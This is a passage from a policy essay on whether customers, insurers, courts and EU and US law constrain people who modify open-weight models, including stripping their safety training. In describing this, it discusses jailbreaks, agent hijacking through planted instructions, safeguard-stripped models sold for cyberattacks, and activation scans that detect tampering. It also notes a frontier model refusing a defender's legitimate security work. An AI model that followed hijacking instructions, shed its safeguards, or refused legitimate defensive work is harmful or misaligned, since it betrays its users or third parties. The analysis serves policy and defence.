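**Companies that adapt models for their own products** are the modifiers that market pressure can reach most easily. A hospital or bank, for example, has clients, insurance and assets. Huang says that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and by Hugging Face's count, over 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts there. Companies that adapt models rarely have a reason to remove safeguards on purpose, though they may weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and 4% to quantized ones, though these figures cover every kind of uploader.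 A bank that trains a model on its own records will normally keep the result private, so surveys of public repositories provide almost no evidence of how well such copies behave.

Criminals often don't need to modify anything. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about models without safeguards. About 20 of these promoted applications built on such models. In the others, experienced users explained how to run models that were already public, as a cheap substitute for paid criminal services. Criminals already hide from the police, and customer complaints or higher insurance premiums don't influence them.

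Thirty-two listings is a small number, and the study ended before the most capable open models appeared. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker could find stripped copies of GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face, some from uploaders who openly advertised models for cyberattacks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering the finished models to everyone creates a different level of risk. A criminal who uses one may have no connection to the hobbyist who stripped it or the volunteer who compressed it, and those two may neither know about the crime nor earn anything from it.

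## Whether customers and insurers press on modifiers

Of all the modifiers, companies that adapt open models for their own products are the most exposed to pressure from customers and insurers. Customers may not put much pressure even on the original developers of open models, although the first premise of the open-weight objection is a concession to the optimists that they do.

### Customers of the original developer

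People who download a model's weights pay its developer nothing, so they can't pressure it by withholding payment. The developer may still have paying customers, as Z.AI does for the GLM models it runs on its own computers. But Z.AI can satisfy those customers with filters on its hosted service, without making the weights any safer.

Tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, suggest that it rarely refused requests where refusal mattered most. It refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive cybersecurity and in biology that can serve either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability on such tasks, so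 Z.AI is unlikely to have thought it too weak to need safeguards.

The US government's test results were more mixed. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, but the model blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models did. It also seemed more resistant than other Chinese open models to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that the model then follows against its user's wishes. A business could lose money or data through hijacking, so it has an obvious reason to want protection from it, but it has much less reason to care whether the model answers a stranger's question about pathogens. GLM-5.2's record is roughly what one would expect if customers' interests had shaped its safety, though its resistance to jailbreaks fits less well, because that mostly protects other people.

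Buyers of Chinese models can rarely compare their safety before choosing one. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results by the day of launch. Developers may test in private, and obscure models count as much as popular ones in this tally. Even so, developers would surely have published more results if many customers had insisted on them.

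There is some demand for such information. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which found all three open models less safe than Claude Opus 4.8 on standard tests and against automated attacks. Ubicloud presumably thought some of its customers cared, but none of the models' developers paid for the study.

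Having paying customers doesn't guarantee strong safeguards in closed models either. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on almost any request, in models from xAI and Google, though those companies can at least fix the models they host.

### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI was more cautious with its next model. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the permanent restriction at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using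 the models most capable of such attacks.

The delay shows that a developer can have reasons for caution even when it gives its weights away. Those reasons may include its reputation, its government's attitude or its own conscience. But Z.AI attributed the delay to the model's abilities, not to customer demand, so the delay is weak evidence for premise 1. It also achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards easily in September.

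### What business customers ask for

Price and control seem to attract businesses to open models more than safety does. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while rivalling them as an agent, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Buyers also give up less ability by choosing open models than they once did. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

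Continuity of supply matters too, and a company that runs downloaded weights avoids the risk that a provider will suspend its model. Shen reported in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) that Anthropic's worldwide suspension of its Fable 5 model in June 2026 raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Z.AI an opening.

Some customers want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A developer of hosted models can check who a customer is and relax refusals for that customer alone. Z.AI can't do this once it has published its weights, so it has to choose between refusing defenders and helping attackers.

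One incident suggests that many users don't consider a developer's safety record. An anonymous model called Ox Alpha quickly became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, before Z.AI confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Its early users didn't know who the developer was, so they could not have chosen the model for its developer's record. Some may only have been experimenting, and a bank would probably have been more careful.

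Businesses care about reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Errors hurt the customer, but when a model fails to refuse a harmful request, the harm usually falls on someone else. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for reliability but weak for misuse, which undermines market-based optimism about misuse even if nobody modifies the weights.

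### Customers of modified models

The selling point of a safety-stripped model is its lack of refusals. If one seller's model refused 2% of requests and a rival's refused 20% at the same price, most people who wanted unrestricted answers would choose the first. Each seller therefore has a commercial reason to remove any remaining refusals.

These customers still want a model that is aligned with its user. A novelist and a fraudster both want it to follow instructions and get facts right, and Halloran's edited copies showed that a modifier can remove refusals without losing either quality. Competition among sellers should then produce models that serve their users increasingly well and offer no protection to anyone else. Novelists pay for these models as much as fraudsters do, because a seller can't easily make a model that is unrestricted only for novelists.

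Hobbyists who want a following face the same demand, even though they sell nothing. One who quietly restored a few refusals for public safety would probably lose followers.

A company that adapts an open model for its own product does face ordinary pressure from customers. If a bank's assistant leaks account details or invents a fee, clients will complain and some will leave. The bank also takes on work that the developer of a hosted model would share. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement as tasks for any organisation that runs the model itself.

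But clients notice some failures much more than others. Suppose a bank's assistant handles a million requests a year, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and fine-tuning raises its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 40%. The number of harmful answers rises from one a year to 40. If the same fine-tuning raises the rate of ordinary mistakes from 1% to 1.1%, the assistant gives about 1,000 more wrong answers a year. The bank will hear about those mistakes from its clients, but the people who received harmful answers asked for them and won't complain. The bank may learn that the assistant refuses less often only when a journalist or a prankster publishes an embarrassing exchange.

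A company that discovers the problem can repair the model or put a filter around it. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, so at least one developer expects companies to want such protection. A filter gives a bank worried about its reputation an inexpensive way to replace some of the safeguards that fine-tuning removed, but a person who downloaded a model without them to avoid refusals has no reason to install one.

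### Whether buyers can detect a tampered model

Buyers can't penalise a seller for damaged safety training unless they can detect the damage. This is usually easy when the safety training was stripped out deliberately, because the makers advertise it. It is harder when a seller passes off an altered model as the original, or doesn't know that fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety training.

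A buyer who has the weights can check whether the file is identical to the developer's by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if any part of it changes. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because harmless quantization also changes the hash. The buyer can also send the model harmful requests and count the refusals. This should catch most accidental losses of refusal behavior, but it is less reliable against a deceptive seller, who could train the model to refuse the requests in well-known tests and answer other harmful ones.

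Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, examined models' internal activity instead. Safety training tends to make this activity differ between harmful and harmless requests, so a weak difference may mean that someone has removed the training. Messenger scanned 14 models with up to 9 billion weights, including ordinary chat models, base models and copies with their safety training removed. The scan classified ten of the 14 (71%) correctly. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

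The errors are more worrying than the average. One stripped copy complied with 97% of harmful requests, but its internal activity looked intact, and comparing it with the original model did not expose it. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models had shown a similar pattern. Another stripped copy passed the basic scan, and only a comparison with the original revealed the change. Across all 14 models, a stronger internal difference went with less compliance, but the correlation was moderate (−0.55).

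The scan did flag one model labeled as an ordinary chat model that complied with 95% of harmful requests. The label would have misled a buyer who trusted it.

Scanning takes less than a minute, so a company choosing a model to download could easily add it to its other checks. But scanning requires the weights. The bank's clients don't have them, and neither do customers who pay to use a model on a seller's computers, so both can only judge the model by its answers.

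### What insurance requires

Insurance can make a modifier more careful only through a series of steps. The modifier has to fear a claim and buy cover against it. The insurer then has to examine the model and charge less if it is safer. Different modifiers drop out at different points:

| Modifier | Where the process fails |
|---|---|
| Anonymous hobbyist | Doesn't expect a claim, being hard to identify and having little to lose |
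| Volunteer repackager | Has no business to insure, even if a claimant could find the person |
| Seller of unrestricted access | May want cover, but can't make the model much safer without losing its customers |
| Company adapting a model | May fear claims and buy cover, but the insurer may not examine the model or adjust the price |
| Criminal | Can't insure deliberate harm |

Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year to insure its AI assistant, and the insurer takes 20% off for using an unmodified model that has passed safety tests. Fine-tuning the model would cost the company that $10,000 discount, so it will fine-tune only if the benefit is worth more than $10,000 a year. If fine-tuning the model on its own records would be worth $60,000, the company will do it and forgo the discount.

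The insurer could do better by offering the discount for any model that passes the tests after its last modification. If testing and repair cost $4,000, the company can have its fine-tuned model and still save $6,000 overall. Repairs can be inexpensive, since a small number of safety examples often restores refusals. Neither version of the discount gives an uninsured hobbyist a reason to comply, because the hobbyist pays no premium.

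### What insurers offer now

Few companies are likely to get such a discount now. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under what insurers call silent cover, older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability that neither mention nor exclude AI. The insurer may have to pay for an AI's mistake, but it hasn't priced the risk, so a company that runs a carefully tested model pays no less than one that runs a stripped copy. Trout and colleagues suspect that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, are too relaxed. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

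Some insurers have responded by excluding AI altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to their general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote the exclusions. One applies to claims "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). It applies equally to a well-guarded Claude model and a Llama model stripped of its safeguards, so it doesn't reward a company for choosing the safer one. But it does make the company bear its own losses, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful than a policy that covers AI losses without mentioning AI.

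Specialist cover is more promising because the insurer has agreed to take on AI risk and needs to know how large it is. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which offered explicit cover for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against drift, a model's loss of accuracy when the world no longer resembles its training data. Armilla, which launched its Lloyd's-backed cover in April 2025, emphasises hallucinations and wider AI liability, while Coalition covers deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied mostly on insurers' public statements because the contracts are generally private, and they regard their count of explicit cover as an upper limit.

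Most advertised AI insurance covers poor performance or particular kinds of misuse, such as deepfakes. An insurer worried about hallucinations will test whether a model's answers are true. That would expose a model that became less accurate when someone removed its refusals, but perhaps not one that stayed just as accurate.

It is unclear whether any insurer yet asks applicants if they have changed a model's weights. In their main recommendations, Trout and colleagues come close to suggesting this question. They advise underwriters to ask about a system's safeguards, to conduct or require tests, including simulated attacks, and to set the price partly by the results. They also suggest considering any standard against which an outside auditor has checked the client. None of these recommendations refers to open or modified models, but the tests would cover modification if the insurer insisted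 on testing the copy in use rather than accepting an audit of the original model.

Another of their proposals works poorly for modified models. They want insurers to work with frontier model developers, who could help track how much a client uses AI and whether its controls are working. Anthropic may be able to provide this information about a company that uses Claude on Anthropic's computers, but Meta has no way to know what a bank has done to its own copy of Llama. An insurer that relied on this monitoring might charge the bank more or decline to cover it, which would discourage harmless fine-tuning as well as dangerous fine-tuning.

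Insurance for modified models is also unusually hard to price. Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for this, since the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They propose using test scores instead. Fraser and colleagues found that small changes in fine-tuning can alter safety unpredictably, so each modified copy needs its own scores. An insurer that collects $50,000 a year from a client can afford a few thousand dollars of testing, but one that collects $1,000 will probably send a questionnaire instead.

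### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can also make clients less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose that spending $4,000 on tests and repairs would reduce a company's expected claims by $10,000 a year. An uninsured company that can pay its claims gains $6,000 by spending the money. A fully insured company whose premium stays the same loses $4,000, because the savings go to the insurer. The company regains its incentive only if the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium.

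Scholars disagree about how often insurers manage this. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued that experience with cybersecurity shows the limits of relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises the examples that sceptics of insurance generally give, in which insurers charged too little in order to win business, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Box-ticking would be a particular problem with modified models, because a company could truthfully report that its model had passed safety tests when the developer had tested the original but nobody had tested the fine-tuned copy.

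Trout, who works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, is more hopeful. Insurers can make clients bear part of each loss, monitor their behavior, set conditions for coverage and refuse to pay when a client breaks them. Trout doesn't think insurers always succeed, and expects them to help most where the harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, because customers already press firms not to harm them. The danger from a stripped model that is good at cyberattacks fits that description reasonably well.

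Trout's argument depends partly on firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning that they could cause more damage than they could pay for. A firm with $5 million in assets that might cause $500 million in damage has at most $5 million at stake, so it has too little reason to be careful. If it had to insure against the whole $500 million, its premium would reflect the full risk. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings has even less at stake, but has no reason to buy this insurance voluntarily and may be impossible to find if the law requires it.

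Trout also does not expect ordinary competition among insurers to produce the full benefit. Trout proposes a legal requirement for catastrophe cover to encourage a single specialised insurer for a few major AI developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Such an insurer could study those companies closely, but it would have no relationship with the thousand or more people who publish stripped models. The dispute between Trout and the sceptics therefore matters mainly for original developers and companies with products to insure, since neither side gives a reason to expect an insurer to influence an anonymous hobbyist.

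Compulsory insurance for developers might still affect modifiers indirectly. If an insurer had to pay for the damage that modified copies cause, it would charge a developer more to cover the release of a dangerous model's weights, or refuse to cover it. The developer might then keep the model closed, so modifiers would have no weights to work from. But the insurer would have to pay only if the law made the original developer liable for what others did with its model.

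## Whether courts and legislation reach modifiers

Courts can reach a company that modifies an open-weight model and sells the result, but they will rarely reach an anonymous hobbyist who gives one away. European product liability law exempts most such gifts even if the hobbyist is identified. It is unsettled whether original developers are liable for what modifiers do. That question may matter more to the open-weight objection than how the law treats hobbyists, because original developers are easy to find and usually have money.

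### What an injured person would have to prove

Suppose a fraudster uses a free model with its refusals removed to write letters that cheat a pensioner out of $20,000. The fraudster disappears, so the pensioner considers suing the person who removed the refusals. To recover her money, she would have to identify that person and prove that they owed her a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. The person would also have to be able to pay.

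She would probably fail at the first step, because nothing in a letter reveals which model wrote it. If the police seized the fraudster's computer and found the model, they might learn the name of an account, but its owner could live anywhere. Sokhansanj found only a tentative name for one of the best-known repackagers.

The duty of care is less of a problem. Tort law, which provides compensation for wrongful harm, in principle requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) applies this duty to modifiers and suggests that the risks they introduce may be easier to foresee, for example when they adapt a model to a specific field. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and advertises it for cyberattacks can hardly argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

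Causation is harder to prove, because the fraudster could have written the letters by hand or used another of the thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face. A court might also decide that the fraudster's crime caused the loss and that the upload was too remote from it. Williams and colleagues expect claimants to struggle even against a known company, because developers know far more than victims about how a model works and how people use it.

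Suppose the pensioner has a 10% chance of identifying the modifier, then a 50% chance of proving a breach of duty, a 20% chance of proving causation and a 50% chance of collecting the money. Her overall chance of being paid is 0.5%, so her $20,000 claim is worth about $100 before legal costs. A hobbyist who worked this out would see almost no financial reason to be careful.

A firm that sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards is much easier to sue, and its records may show what the fraudster asked for. The pensioner would at least have a defendant, though causation would still be difficult to prove.

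### The European Union's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it.

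Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. In *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, Michot and Kristensen (2026) place such people in the first tier of defendants, alongside the makers of finished products and components. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that changing a model's weights to disable its refusals is typically a substantial modification because it makes the model more dangerous, however little computing power it takes.

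The hobbyist still escapes liability. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 14, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, putting such software on an open repository doesn't count as making it available on the market unless the uploader does so commercially. Whether a model with public weights and secret training data is open-source software is debatable, but this may not matter for the hobbyist, because the directive defines making a product available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who uploads a stripped model for fun has not placed it on the market, which is a complete defence under Article 11.

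The exemption ends if the uploader charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Recital 14 doesn't mention donations, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist who accepts tips keeps the exemption.

A firm that sells access can't avoid liability this way, because the directive covers software that customers use over the internet as well as software they download. Nor can a firm avoid it by paying someone else to remove a model's restrictions, since the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product made or sells it under their own name. That definition covers companies like the one 10a Labs identified, which had commissioned its unrestricted model from a well-known producer. If a firm builds a hobbyist's free upload into a commercial product, recital 15 makes the firm, not the hobbyist, liable for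 defects in the upload.

The seller would have a weak defence in arguing that people who buy an "uncensored" model know what they are getting. Courts must ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and a warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe. A better defence is that a model which obeys a criminal isn't defective. Recital 31 requires courts to consider foreseeable misuse, but only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples, a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, are very different from fraud. If a court did find a defect, however, Article 13 would prevent the fraudster's part in the harm from reducing what the firm owed the victim.

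The directive also compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A pensioner loses her savings to a fraud | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Malware wipes a family's photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Malware wipes a company's records | No, the data are professional |
| A fake nude image causes a medically certified depression | Possibly, as psychological injury, but not for the loss of privacy itself |
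| A hospital's AI model recommends a dangerous dose and injures a patient | Yes |

Fraud and attacks on companies, two of the main worries about stripped models, therefore fall outside the directive even when the defendant is a firm that could pay damages. National tort law may still cover them, but claimants usually have to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg say this is sometimes impossible for an individual when several organisations have contributed to a model. They regret that the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that was meant to help.

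The rules are much stricter for a company that adapts a model for its own product. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own notes and the model then recommends a dangerous dose. A court can order the hospital to disclose evidence and presume that the model was defective if the hospital refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely.

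The hospital could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. That defence suits a car with new tyres better than a neural network, because fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. The hospital's best evidence would be that the original model gives the same bad answer to the same question. Hacker and Holweg recommend that modifiers run such comparisons before anything goes wrong. The comparisons would also reveal many accidental losses of safety training.

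Courts may not treat every dangerous change as a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) requires that the modification increase the risk or create a new or different hazard, and that it change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. On a literal reading of the article, a firm that later made a similar change could argue that OpenAI had foreseen it, and that the firm was therefore not a manufacturer. Under the looser test in Recital 39, a change in the risk profile is enough.

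Models already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, as Michot and Kristensen explain, but a substantial modification creates a new product. A firm that removes the safeguards from an old Llama model and sells it in 2027 could therefore be liable under the new directive, even though the directive didn't cover Meta's original release.

The directive lets governments compensate victims through special schemes when nobody can pay. Such a scheme would help victims, but it would give modifiers no reason to be careful unless they had to contribute to it.

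### Whether an open licence keeps the developer liable

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. Meta could point out that its model refused dangerous requests on the day of release. But Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) defines control to include authorising or consenting to a modification by someone else, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model.

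Taken literally, these articles would keep the original developer liable for changes its licence permits, contrary to the usual view of who pays. The modifier would not count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2), which covers only modifications outside the original manufacturer's control. Meta, for example, would be liable for a stripped version of one of its models that another firm sold to the public.

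Courts may well reject this reading. Under recital 18 of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. The recital concerns components, not changes to the product itself, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer that publishes weights and does not know who will alter them. "Controlled" would also be an odd description of millions of downloads on private machines. Hacker and Holweg treat the modifier as the new manufacturer and assume that an original provider who escapes liability no longer has any control over the modified model.

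The literal reading still has some support, because a licence that expressly grants a right to modify goes further than one that merely doesn't prohibit modification. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that the developer would have to prove that the modification happened outside its control, which may be hard if the developer still updates the model.

The point about updates is stronger for hosted models than for downloaded ones. Under Article 4(5), a product is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply updates for it. But the developer of a downloaded model can't install an update on anyone's computer, and recital 51 protects manufacturers when an owner fails to install a safety update.

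A developer could reduce the danger by using its licence to forbid the removal of safeguards, since it would then not have authorised that modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that such restrictions could disqualify a developer from the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which require that users be free to modify the model. But the most capable models, whose copies are the most dangerous without safeguards, don't qualify for these exemptions, so their developers would lose little under the Act by adding the restriction.

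All of this assumes the original release was commercial. A release probably counts as commercial if a company gives away the weights to attract customers to its paid service, because the directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge. A university that published a model purely for research would have a much better claim to the exemption.

### When a modifier has duties under the AI Act

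The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies on regulation rather than compensation. It places duties on providers, the organisations that develop general-purpose models, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own names. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document their models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must test them and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are public.

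A modifier can also become a provider, but the European Commission has set the threshold very high. Under its guidance as of April 2026, a modifier counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

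6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

If training the original model took 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, some 800,000 times the computing used in the fine-tuning. The modifier would need to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Even for a model at that level, the fine-tuning would be about 8,000 times too small. Merging models involves no training, and editing a model's weights to remove its refusals takes very little computing.

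Crossing the threshold would change little for most modifiers, who would have to document only their changes and the new training data. The Commission says it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, which is reasonable for a hospital that fine-tunes carefully.

The threshold only indicates how the Commission will enforce the Act. The guidance isn't legally binding, the Commission promises to assess cases individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the underlying question as whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing power is a passable proxy for generality and capabilities but a poor one for risk, since a model's refusals can disappear after training on 100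 harmless examples.

Responding to a draft of the guidance, Hacker and Holweg object that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour dramatically. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the Act's duties fell only on original developers, nobody would have to test the resulting model. A threshold that almost no modifier reaches has nearly the same effect. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* likewise identifies possible loopholes for fine-tuned, open-source and non-commercial models, and a model that a hobbyist has stripped of its safeguards can be all three.

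The two laws could also interact badly. Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act to count automatically as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, and vice versa. If courts adopted both this link and the Commission's threshold, almost no modifier would count as a manufacturer, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to AI. Courts don't have to do this, because the Commission's guidance covers only the AI Act. But the law firm Freshfields also expects the interaction to cause problems, because the Act has no explicit concept of substantial modification for general-purpose models.

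### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of either European law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main legal control on advanced AI until legislators pass stronger regulation, and argues that negligence is the best basis for liability. Negligence requires a claimant to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but it applies to individuals as well as businesses, so a hobbyist who gives a model away is not automatically exempt.

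In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that people who donate software or AI models should have to take due care, even if they mean well and the gift is useful. Choi traces the common assumption that open-source developers have immunity to an old and discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Courts now expect charities to take due care.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025), an earlier article by the same scholar, develops the argument through donated food and blood. It recounts that the common law made no allowance for the charitable nature of a donation, and that legislatures later created limited safe harbours for donors. A similar rule for AI might protect a volunteer who fine-tuned a model on Icelandic prose and unknowingly weakened its refusals. It would be strange to extend that protection to someone who removed the refusals on purpose, since a food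 donor's safe harbour is not meant for people who knowingly give away poisoned food.

Choi makes a good case that giving a model away should not excuse carelessness. But that argument settles only the question of duty, which was the easiest part of the pensioner's claim. She would still have to find the hobbyist, prove causation and collect the money.

The pensioner's purely financial loss is another obstacle, because American courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts should compensate them when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That could help someone whom an AI agent defrauded on its own initiative, but it is less clear that it would help the pensioner, because the wrongdoer in her case was a person who used the model as a tool.

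American product liability law is less likely to reach hobbyists, because it generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. Ramakrishnan also lists open-source release among the areas where the law's scope is limited. A firm that sold access to a model stripped of its safeguards would be a more natural defendant, though courts would first have to treat the model as a product rather than a service or speech.

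State laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models, largely exclude small modifiers by design. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Those thresholds suit a law about how large companies manage catastrophic risks, but they exclude a hobbyist who spends $1,200 to strip the safeguards from one of those companies' models. In European liability law, by contrast, Hacker and Holweg stress that small firms generally remain as liable as large ones, even where the AI Act gives them lighter duties.

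### Lawsuits and criminal offences

American courts have begun to hear the first substantial group of tort cases about general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's examples include *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both brought against companies that offer chatbots to the public. Much of the new legislation on AI liability responds to similar allegations, especially that chatbots have driven users to suicide. Unlike the families in these cases, the victim of a modified model on a private computer usually doesn't know which model was used or who ran it.

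This may be one reason little evidence connects modified models to particular injuries. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that a direct causal link is hard to prove, and that journalists tend to report how someone misused an AI system without asking whether anyone had modified the underlying model. An absence of lawsuits would therefore be weak evidence that modified models are harmless, and better evidence that modifiers have little reason to fear being sued.

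The clearest harms so far involve images. Modified versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion have made it easier to produce realistic fake pictures of real people, and the press has reported many cases of fake pornography. Williams and colleagues could not establish that modified models produced the images in those cases, though they think it plausible for some. Services that "nudify" photographs of clothed people need websites and customers, so they are easier to act against than the modifiers whose models they may use. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024.

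An older case shows how courts might treat a business that profits from a modified language model. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box, even though an automatic system produced them, if it failed to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to people who fine-tune AI models or make them available to the public. A firm that ignored complaints about its modified model would risk liability under this rule. A hobbyist could comply by deleting the upload, but any copies that volunteers had already made would remain.

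Criminal law avoids some of the weaknesses of lawsuits. The police can compel a website to reveal who owns an account, and a prison sentence deters people who have no money. A criminal offence can also target the model itself, so prosecutors don't have to trace a particular injury back to it. The British government took this approach in a 2025 bill, which Williams and colleagues describe as creating an offence for AI models optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse.

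Such an offence works because the model has no legitimate use. Legislators could not easily extend it to all stripped language models, because novelists and security testers, as well as criminals, use them. If possessing a model that answers dangerous questions were a crime, many base models would also be illegal, since nobody has trained them to refuse. A narrower offence of distributing a model intending to help criminals would be easier to defend, but it would not cover most hobbyists, who have no such intention and whose uploads are just as useful to a fraudster.

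### Whether the original developer should pay

The first argument for holding original developers liable is that liability can be enforced against them, since they are few and known by name. They also decide whether the weights become public. Hacker and Holweg defend regulating original developers on the economic principle of the least-cost avoider, under which the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They apply it to original developers because it is usually cheaper for one company to build in safeguards than for a thousand others to add their own.

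Developers also can't plausibly claim to be surprised when someone removes a model's safety training, because researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 how cheap it is to do. The law already recognises this kind of responsibility in other industries. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio judgment under which failing to design a product to prevent a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

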